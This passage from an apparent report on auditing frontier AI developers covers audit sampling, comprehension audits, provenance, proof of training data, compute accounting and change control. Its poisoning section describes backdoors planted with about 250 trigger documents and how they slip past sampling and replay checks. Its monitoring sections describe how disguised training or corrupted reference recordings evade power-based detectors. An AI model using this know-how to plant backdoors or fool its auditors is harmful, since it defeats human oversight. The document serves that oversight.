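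The same standard gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. This check cannot reveal debts that the company never recorded. Likewise, a sample from a developer's list of training runs cannot reveal a run missing from the list. Before sampling, the auditor should compare the list with the records of computing use. If the developer then fails to produce a selected item, the auditor should treat it as a possible fault rather than draw a replacement. Otherwise, the developer could keep bad items out of the sample by failing to produce them.

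### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose using samples to check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, which logs do not record directly. They worry that as AI takes over more of the coding and experiments, staff will approve work they cannot explain. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires proof of this understanding for development to continue.

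Auditors sample "contributions", meaningful pieces of research work that change the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. A contribution could be a completed experiment and its conclusions, a change to the training recipe or the addition of a new dataset. It is defined by its purpose and effect, not its size, so it may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much AI did. If auditors sampled single code changes instead, a sprawling project would have hundreds of chances of being selected, while a short but critical change would have one.

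The auditors need technical expertise, time to learn the company's methods, and the months of deep access that Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2. They follow code changes, experiments, releases and the allocation of computing power. They can audit only a fixed number of contributions, so they choose some because they are important or novel, some to cover different teams, and some because there are signs that nobody is reviewing the work. They should also choose some at random, either overall or within each organisational unit, so that they can measure trends over time.

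While preparing, the auditors may decide that a contribution does not need an audit and write a "screening report" to explain why. They cannot do this with contributions drawn at random, because the detection formula would no longer hold if they could skip work that looked well understood but wasn't.

The auditors study the code, results and decision records before the contributors know about the audit. The contributors then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence, where they have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No single person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

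Bodkin and colleagues expect deep understanding of the design, the software and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, so studying afterward for the meeting should not be enough to pass.

Two invented cases in the paper illustrate the difference between a pass and a fail. In one, a team has built a system that tests variants of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team lead says the system excludes tests that stop early, but a follow-up question reveals that the code fills in the missing results with the median of the other runs, so a variant whose test never finished could be promoted. The team fails, although a reviewer had checked every code change. In the other case, an engineer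 cannot explain an odd test result and defends a flawed analysis of it, but understands what was done and what remains unresolved. That team passes with recommendations, because poor scientific judgment is not the same as a lack of understanding. A pass therefore does not certify that the work is correct or safe.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure, and one critical gap in understanding is enough for a failure. After a conditional pass, the team must fix the gap by a deadline. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the affected work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors verify the remedy. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. A team can appeal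 to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline or effect on their performance reviews, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues use the detection formula to calculate how many audits would find at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
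|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

On these figures, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal a company where a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5 per cent of the work would fail, they would find no failure about 42 per cent of the time. The table assumes that work is selected at random, that failures are independent, and that auditors recognise every failure. Teams that share a manager and the same tools may fail together, so auditors who drew from only a few teams could not rely on the table. Auditors should also count the failures, not just note whether there was one, because exactly one failure in 17 audits has a 37 per cent chance if the true rate is 5 per cent, but only a 4 per cent chance if it is 25 per cent.

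This is still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues say that the grading rules are immature and that the method has no real-world record. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with two outside auditors and no binding consequences. The pilot would test whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 per cent of the time. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the developer's.

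The pilot could not show whether the audits work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not distinguish between staff who understood their work well and an examination that was too easy. One way to check would be to have some staff defend work they had no part in, without telling the auditors. If those staff passed, the examination would be too easy. Learning whether teams that pass make fewer dangerous mistakes would take longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting outside evaluators, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

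### Human review in open-source projects

To support their concern, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. The median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, and the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

The share of merged requests with a human reviewer stayed at about 80 per cent where no AI use was detected. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower where there were traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments. They wrote about 4 per thousand lines of code in early 2024, but by June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on requests without detected AI use and 1.4 on those with it.

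Part of this fall comes from requests getting longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments per request, a much smaller drop than in comments per line. This is still concerning because a longer change should normally need more discussion.

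The researchers also looked at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter. The share of these accounts' requests with a human reviewer fell from roughly half to 20 per cent. But among repositories active in every quarter studied, the share was 44 per cent in June 2026, close to its starting level. Much of the overall fall therefore seems to come from changes in which projects the data covers.

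Open-source projects may differ from frontier developers, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore use such figures only as hints about where to audit.

### Where random sampling fails

Random sampling works poorly when a few bad items can do serious harm. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few such documents may be enough. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

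The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more data, up to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). The researchers added to each dataset 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. They repeated each of the 24 set-ups three times, producing 72 models. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

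With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not reliably work. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even after increasing the clean data a hundredfold.

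Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The team also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. The team did not check whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training.

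Later findings on whether the effects of poisoning survive post-training are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used far more poison than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, but some effect remained at about 500,000. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference, and more of it in larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15 per cent in one with 1.3 billion. Both studies used small models, and the planted behaviours differed, so neither result establishes what would happen in frontier models.

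For an auditor, the difficulty is that 250 documents are so hard to find. Suppose they lie in a dataset of a billion. The fault rate is then 0.00000025, and a random sample of a million documents has only a 22 per cent chance of containing even one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad document, the auditor needs to sample about 12 million. Reading them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one person. Even if a sample of a million contains no bad documents, the full dataset could still contain nearly 3,000, twelve times as many as the attack needed.

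A program can scan the whole dataset, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample, but the scan only works if the program can recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues had their best poisoning results with documents written as ordinary prose. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model, but that advantage is only useful to a defender who knows what to look for.

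Besides sampling documents, the auditor can plant harmless test documents in a copy of the data and see whether the developer's filter removes them. If the filter catches 299 out of 299, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of documents of that kind. This evidence is useful but limited, since an attacker who submitted 25,000 such documents could still get about 250 past a filter with a 1 per cent miss rate. The auditor can also examine the data's sources, because the developer may have far fewer suppliers and websites than documents.

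### Deterring deliberate violations

Accidental faults do not depend on the auditor's plans, but people may behave differently if they know what the auditor will examine. Suppose a manager is considering whether to skip a required safety test. Skipping it brings a gain G if nobody finds out and a cost F if somebody does. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected benefit is (1 − *p*)G − *p*F. This is negative, and the violation does not pay, when

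*p* > G/(G + F)

If a manager gains 2 units by skipping the test undetected and loses 8 if caught, the detection probability has to exceed 2/10, or 20 per cent, to deter this. If the manager loses only 2 when caught, it has to exceed 50 per cent.

To detect a violation, the auditor must both select the item and recognise the violation. The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) therefore includes the chance that an inspection catches a violator. If the auditor recognises half of the violations, the chance of selection in the first example must exceed 40 per cent. If the auditor recognises only one in six, even inspecting everything would not be enough. The audit would then need a better test or a higher penalty.

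If a component has no chance of being selected for audit, no penalty can deter a profitable violation there, and staff who want to cut corners can move the work into it. Every component should therefore have some chance of selection, including those ranked lowest for risk. In financial auditing, Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) also requires that all items "have a chance of selection", but its reason is that a sample otherwise cannot support a conclusion about the whole.

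The developer can also learn from past visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods, and an inspected party who can count them. In the simplest case, with one inspection for two periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. If the visit comes in the first period, the inspected party knows that none is left and can safely violate in the second. An auditor can avoid this by deciding at random in each period whether to visit, regardless of earlier visits, or by keeping the number of visits secret.

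Committing to inspections in advance also helps. In the game described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), both sides choose freely, and some violations always remain in equilibrium. If violations stopped, the inspector would have no reason to pay for inspections, and without inspections, violations would become worthwhile again. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule beforehand, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. An audit contract could fix a minimum rate of random checks so that neither a good record nor a tight budget would reduce it.

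In these models, the person who decides on a violation bears both the gain and the cost. In a company, however, a manager may get the credit for an early release while shareholders pay the fine. Comprehension audits deliberately avoid penalizing individuals, so any deterrence has to come from the pause on the team's releases. The threshold also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, which can only be reduced by finding and fixing them.

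### Random, stratified and risk-cued selection

Auditors can sample at random from all contributions, sample at random within groups (stratified selection), or choose contributions that show warning signs (risk-cued selection). Suppose a developer produced 1,000 contributions in a year, and the auditor marks 100 as high-risk and can examine 50 in total. The table uses the detection formula to estimate the chance of finding at least one bad contribution in two situations. In the first, the marks are useful because 20 per cent of the marked contributions are bad, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. In the second, the marks are misleading because none of the marked contributions are bad, but 3 per cent of the rest are.

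| Selection of 50 contributions | Useful marks | Misleading marks |
|---|---|---|
| Random from all 1,000 | 77% | 75% |
| Stratified: 5 marked, 45 others | 79% | 75% |
| Stratified: 25 marked, 25 others | Over 99% | 53% |
| Risk-cued: 50 marked | Almost 100% | 0% |

Risk-cued selection, which samples the items marked as risky, is the most efficient method when the auditor knows where the problems are, but it is useless when the auditor is wrong. Drawing half the sample from marked items and half from unmarked ones keeps most of the benefit and still gives the auditor a reasonable chance of discovering that the marks are wrong.

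Results from a stratified sample need to be weighted by the size of each group. If the marked group is a tenth of the total, and the auditor examines 25 contributions from each group and finds five bad ones among the marked and none among the rest, the better estimate of the overall fault rate is (0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 0%) = 2 per cent. The unweighted rate, five in 50, is 10 per cent because marked contributions make up half the sample. Weighting can't correct results from contributions selected purely by risk cues, because nobody examined the rest. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, therefore distinguishes selecting specific items from sampling.

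Choosing audits by risk cues also leaves fewer to deter violations elsewhere. If an auditor picks 17 of 100 contributions at random, each contribution has a 17 per cent chance of selection. That deters a violation if the loss from being caught is at least five times the gain, assuming the auditor would recognise the violation. If the auditor uses 12 of the 17 audits on contributions with risk cues, a contribution without them has only about a 5 per cent chance of selection, and the loss has to be about 19 times the gain.

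The PCAOB has long experience of this trade-off, because it also inspects accounting firms' audits of companies. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, it selects most audits based on risk and some at random. It warns in its *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* that the audits it reviews are not a representative sample of a firm's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, said in 2016 that selecting more broadly, perhaps at random, could show how firms' quality controls work across a wider range of audits.

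An AI auditor who combines random checks with checks prompted by signs of risk should report the two sets of results separately, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend. Only the random set would support an estimate for the whole component.

All three methods depend on preventing the developer from influencing which items are chosen. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* state that an inspected firm has no opportunity to limit or influence the selection. Selections can still leak, however. Six auditors at the accounting firm KPMG improperly received advance information about coming inspections from a PCAOB employee, according to CFO. An AI auditor can reduce this risk by drawing the sample only after obtaining the complete list of items and a protected copy of their records.

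## Tying audited parts to the system in use and keeping findings current

An audit finding applies only to what the auditor examined. An auditor may test a checkpoint well and still learn little about the public service if the developer has since trained the model further, compressed its weights or changed its filters. The auditor has to confirm that the examined data, weights and filters are the ones in use, and repeat this check because the developer may change any of them soon afterward.

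A product's name is poor evidence of which model is behind it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found that 45.83 per cent of the endpoints failed an identity test. Some answers from services sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. A frontier developer is less likely to sell another company's model than to give the auditor an outdated version of its own, but the auditor has to rule out both.

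### Following one model from dataset to service

A provenance record shows which inputs and process produced an artifact, and when. Most records use cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character of the file gives a different string. An auditor who keeps the hash of a tested checkpoint can later confirm that another file is identical to it without storing the weights. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the hash.

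An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes the main standards in conventional software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies a record of who or what ran a build, with which instructions, settings and inputs, and uses a format called in-toto for the signed statement. Sigstore lets developers sign with short-lived keys linked to their online identity, and records the signatures in a public log. A developer can describe a training run in the same way, with the training cluster as the builder and the dataset and code as inputs.

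The table follows one model through the hypothetical developer's pipeline.

| Handover | Record | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered dataset to pre-training | Hashes of all documents; signed record of the filter version | The training team received this exact dataset | Whether the filter removed the right material |
| Pre-training to post-training | Build attestation with hashes of the data, code and checkpoint | Which inputs the developer declared for this checkpoint | Whether the run also used undeclared data |
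| Post-training to capability tests | Signed model; attestation with hashes of the environments and graders | The testers received the release candidate | Whether the graders rewarded good behaviour and the tests were adequate |
| Release candidate to public service | Signed configuration; AI bill of materials | Which models, datasets, filters and software the developer lists for the product | Whether the list is complete and the servers run what it describes |

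The developer can hash each document in a dataset of a billion, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. Proving that a particular document belongs to the set then takes only about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing. Proving that a document is absent is harder, because a search by hash finds only exact copies and would miss a forbidden document with one extra space.

Model signing applies a signature to the weights and accompanying files. An AI bill of materials lists the components of the whole product, including those from other companies, which are easy to overlook. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from earlier research, showed them to 128 practitioners, and added one on external components and supply chains in response to their comments.

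The model in public use often has a different hash from the tested checkpoint. Developers may compress the weights to make answers cheaper, which changes the hash even if nobody did anything wrong. The auditor then needs a signed record of the conversion and should repeat some tests on the compressed version.

An accurate, validly signed record can also describe a harmful process. According to Enyedi, attackers inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion software, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them through the company's trusted, signed update channel. Similarly, an attestation could correctly identify a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents, or a grader that rewards cheating. Lupo and colleagues point out that provenance systems and AI bills of materials preserve evidence, but somebody still has to decide which claim that evidence supports and whether it is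 current.

The developer also writes most of the records. If the auditor receives the hashes on the day of each handover, the developer cannot change the files later without detection, but it could have written false records in the first place. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the stored files, but checking whether the developer reported the training steps honestly requires redoing some of the computation.

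### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints it saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the verifier makes three cheaper checks:

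1. The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document would change the order completely, which makes it very hard to find a false dataset that fits the finished weights.
2. A model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. For a sample of documents, the verifier subtracts the model's loss (its prediction error) on each document from its average loss on unseen documents. The difference should jump at the checkpoint that follows the document's declared place in the run.
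3. The verifier retrains a few segments between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware.

The first two checks use about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, and retraining adds to that. In experiments, mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the checks exposed invented checkpoints, runs spliced together from two models, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped. They would not reliably catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so they cannot rule out a planted backdoor. They also do not apply to reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of frontier model training, because the developer does not know the data before the run starts.

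*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Software running alongside the training writes a signed, append-only chain of entries, each containing a hash of the data and compact summaries of the weights before and after the update. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19 per cent more time and 11 per cent more memory. The method detected nearly all data changes large enough to count as effective poisoning.

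In those tests, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly across the run, but an attacker might concentrate it in a few updates. If undeclared data affects *k* updates and the software replays each update with a probability of 1 per cent, it will replay at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is 92 per cent for 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, but under 10 per cent if the attacker puts them all in ten updates. An auditor worried about small, concentrated additions would need a much higher replay rate. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised piece of software on its own machines.

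Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for some of that trust. They prove mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that each training step used the declared data and weights, and proofs that a run had a certain property. The second kind is still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and say such methods are usually too slow to be practical. The proof must also be bound to the registered checkpoint, as *VRMaaS* (2026) requires in its design for reward models. Otherwise a provider could prove a correct computation with one set of weights and present it as evidence about another.

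### Recognising a model from its answers

An auditor can also test a model's identity from outside, because models differ in how they answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often a service gives each one-word answer to trivial prompts. *Forty Questions* (2026) focuses on the unusual answers a given model tends to repeat when it gets requests such as "Name a color". With forty answers, its method picked the correct model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. In a check of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. Of the other four, one served a substituted model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unresolved.

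These tests take few resources and need no cooperation, but picking a model out of 94 is easier than distinguishing two checkpoints of the same model, which is the auditor's usual task. Harmless changes also alter a model's answers. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes including the authorised deployments in the claim, then checking whether any one of them explains all the evidence. For an audit, the developer could supply a signed list of permitted system prompts, reasoning modes and numerical formats.

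A signature based on a model's exact output probabilities is harder to imitate. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the logarithms of these probabilities lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that depends on the weights. There is no known practical way to produce values on that ellipse without the weights. But the developer has the weights, so it could send the auditor's questions to the audited model and customers' questions to another. The auditor should therefore run identity tests through ordinary customer accounts.

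### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which software a server has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it loads. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against an approved list. If the approved software also hashes the weights and filter settings, the auditor can check whether the machine that answers customers is running the tested version.

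*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes workload "receipts" that could show that a deployed model had passed an evaluation or that certain safeguards were in place. This evidence depends on the manufacturer, the supply chain and the secrecy of the key. It also covers only the machines that report, and a harmful model passes the check if its hash is on the approved list. The trials by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used small systems outside production. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only in their highest assurance level.

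### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the total computing a developer used, whereas hashes, proofs and attestations all start from a component that somebody has listed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting as verifying how much AI computing a developer used and checking that the developer's declared uses explain nearly all of it.

The example developer has 10,000 AI chips, which gives 1,000,000 chip-days over 100 days.

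| Declared use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 600,000 |
| Reinforcement learning and safety post-training | 150,000 |
| Public service, internal agents and capability tests | 130,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 60,000 |
| **Total declared** | **940,000** |
| **Unexplained** | **60,000** |

The gap equals 600 chips running throughout the period. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in the missing time. That is a fiftieth of the training threshold in the Illinois law, but it could be enough to retrain an existing model substantially. When the auditor asks about the gap, the developer might find that a research team had trained a version of a model that does not refuse requests and kept it on an internal server. None of the eight components covers that model, so an auditor who checked each component perfectly would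 have missed it.

Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An honest developer's accounts can therefore show a large gap, which gives a dishonest developer an excuse for the computing used in a hidden run. Counting chip-days avoids this problem, but a chip's utilisation can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so a developer could declare light work on a chip while training on it. The auditor would have to re-run a sample of the declared jobs to see how much computing they need. The method also covers only the clusters that the auditor knows about, so the auditor has to look for rented computing in invoices and bank records.

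Electrical measurements could help check whether the declared work is real. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training in simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. An operator who varied the work in each training step could hide up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs were still detectable over a day. In small experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

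*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect prohibited training from the current a chip draws. The verifier records the current during permitted work, then looks for anything different. On a real chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of prohibited training, including five kinds of disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used only one chip and a small model, and the operators did not adapt to the detector.

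The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. When the recording left out a type of permitted work, the monitor raised constant false alarms, so the verifier would notice the mistake. A corrupted recording was harder to detect, because the monitor could still appear to work. After Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor failed to flag any part of one run in which training shared the chip with permitted work. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so testing it on known, undisguised training would not have exposed the problem.

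### Readiness in 2026

| Method | What goes in | What the auditor checks | Published cost or accuracy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Data, code, and checkpoints or update records | Whether the declared data produces the recorded weights | 1.3% extra computation before retraining; up to 19% more time with continuous records | Works on models of up to 2 billion parameters; reinforcement-learning data remains a gap |
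| Statistical signature | Answers or output probabilities | Whether the service matches a reference model | 92.5% correct among 94 models after 40 answers | Usable now from outside, but weaker for close variants |
| Compute accounting | Chip inventory, job logs, possibly power readings | Whether declared uses explain the total | 96% of undisguised runs detected in simulation; at least 99.9% of training windows on one chip | Auditors can compare logs now; power sensing is experimental |
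| Hardware attestation | Signed hashes from the chips | Whether approved software and weights are running | No single accuracy rate, since the result depends on the security of the chip and its key | Small trials outside production |

In 2026 an auditor can realistically combine signed hashes, comparisons of computing logs and identity tests through customer accounts. These checks would catch many honest mistakes, such as an outdated test checkpoint or a forgotten research model, but a developer could still deceive the auditor, for example by falsifying the logs before signing them.

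### How often to repeat each check

Even a running system that exactly matches the version the auditor examined will diverge from it over time, often through small changes that nobody considers important on their own. This is called configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes.

| Frequency | What it covers | Application to the example developer |
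|---|---|---|
| Periodic, for example once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, release procedures, incident response, general security | Interview decision-makers; test the security of the weights |
| After an event | Training runs, post-training, releases, incidents | Review new graders; repeat capability tests on a new release |
| Continuous and automated | Behaviour of the public service, configuration, patterns of use | Compare filter settings with the approved values; watch agents' permissions |

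Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that speed of change should not be the only criterion, because a rare change can carry a high risk. A company's security practices may change slowly, for example, but a single new permission can expose the weights in a minute. The auditor can review the security programme once a year and have software check the access list every hour.

Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. If a daily test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore treats auditing after deployment as a statistical problem of detecting violations under uncertainty. An auditor can require several bad results before raising an alarm, as Kimpson does by waiting for three flagged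 windows out of five. This reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real problem.

### Validity conditions and automatic downgrading

A finding is easier to keep current if it includes the conditions under which it holds. An auditor who writes only that "the safeguards are effective" has nothing to monitor. A better version would include the model's hash, the filter version and threshold, the product name and the date of the attack tests. Software can then compare those conditions with the live configuration.

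Brundage and colleagues propose automatically flagging or downgrading a certification after a material change until the auditor has reviewed the change. Companies should announce such changes in advance. Information security and aviation already have similar rules. An aviation organisation, for instance, must seek to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. An automatic expiry date provides some protection when a developer fails to report a change.

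Recalculating the conclusion is quick once the evidence exists. The program by Lupo and colleagues updated its verdict within 1.1 milliseconds of a policy change, and took at most 1.62 seconds to update 1,000 separate verdicts. Those times exclude running new tests. Repeating the attacks on a frontier model's safeguards could take weeks, so a downgraded finding may stay downgraded for some time.

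### Change-impact analysis

Engineers use change-impact analysis to decide what to check again after a change. The auditor keeps a map of which evidence and assumptions support each finding. When a component changes, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Withdraw the findings whose evidence came from the old version of the component.
2. Identify the findings that assume something about the component's output.
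3. Test whether the new version still meets those assumptions. If it does, the findings that depend on them can stand.
4. If it does not, repeat the process for each component that those findings cover.

The contracts in a modular safety case provide much of the information needed to map each change to the findings it affects. Replacing the pre-trained checkpoint would require withdrawing nearly every finding about the model's behaviour, although the audit of the company's incident procedures might still hold. Changing who can access the stored model weights would mainly affect findings about weight security and internal agents.

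Changing the policy for judging a system does not make the evidence out of date. If a company decides to accept less risk, for instance, the program by Lupo and colleagues keeps the evidence and applies the new standard to it.

### When only a safety classifier's threshold changes

The example developer uses a classifier, a small model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to help with biological weapons. The service blocks answers that score at least 0.5. After complaints from biology students, the developer raises the threshold to 0.7 and changes nothing else.

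| Earlier finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, pre-training, graders and safety post-training | Stands | The model's weights have not changed |
| Capability tests without safeguards | Stands | The classifier was not part of these tests |
| Deployment safeguards block serious help | Lapses | The classifier now blocks fewer answers |
| Monitoring detects repeated attempts | Lapses | Blocked answers trigger the alerts |
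| Internal agents cannot provide such help unnoticed | Needs a check | The internal version may use the same classifier |
| Weight security | Stands | The threshold does not affect access to the weights |
| The model gives no serious help with biological weapons | Downgraded | It depends on the lapsed findings |

The monitoring finding is the easiest to overlook because the monitoring system itself hasn't changed. If the system suspends an account after three blocked answers, a user whose answers score 0.6 will no longer be suspended, because those answers are no longer blocked.

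The auditor may be able to reuse some evidence from the earlier tests, in which it sent 1,000 disguised requests and the model answered 50 of them with serious help. The classifier scored 46 of those answers at 0.5 or more and 35 at 0.7 or more. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore increases the number that reach the user from 4 to 15, or from 0.4 to 1.5 per cent of requests. The auditor can calculate this immediately only because the testers saved the scores. If they had recorded only whether each answer was blocked, they would have to run the attacks again.

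Even with the scores, the calculation probably understates the problem, because the testers designed their requests to get past a threshold of 0.5, and attackers can now use simpler methods that the old threshold would have stopped. The auditor should report 1.5 per cent as provisional, run a short new round of attacks, and restore the main finding only if the result meets the original standard.

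### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers want to improve the software after approval. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new review.

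An auditor and a frontier developer could agree on a similar plan. For example, the developer could move the classifier's threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, as long as the safeguards still stopped 99 per cent of a confidential set of attacks and the auditor received the results within a day. The change to 0.7 would fall outside the plan and trigger a review. The auditor would not have to investigate every small adjustment, and the developer would know beforehand which changes might delay a release.

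The comparison has limits. The manufacturer of a device that looks for tumours in scans can test a change against that use, but a general-purpose model has no defined use to test against, and its attackers adapt to each change. A private plan would also lack a regulator's approval unless a law provided for it.

Small permitted changes can also add up. If a plan allows any change that lowers the blocking rate by less than two percentage points, ten changes of one point each would lower it by ten points without triggering a review. The plan should therefore require comparing each new version with the one the auditor examined, not with the previous version.

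### What counts as a material change

Downgrading and change plans both depend on knowing which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on this for AI. One possible rule is to repeat the audit whenever the weights change. This is easy to automate with hashes, but it would require the same audit for a trivial correction as for a major training run, and the new classifier threshold and any new tools or permissions would not trigger an audit at all.

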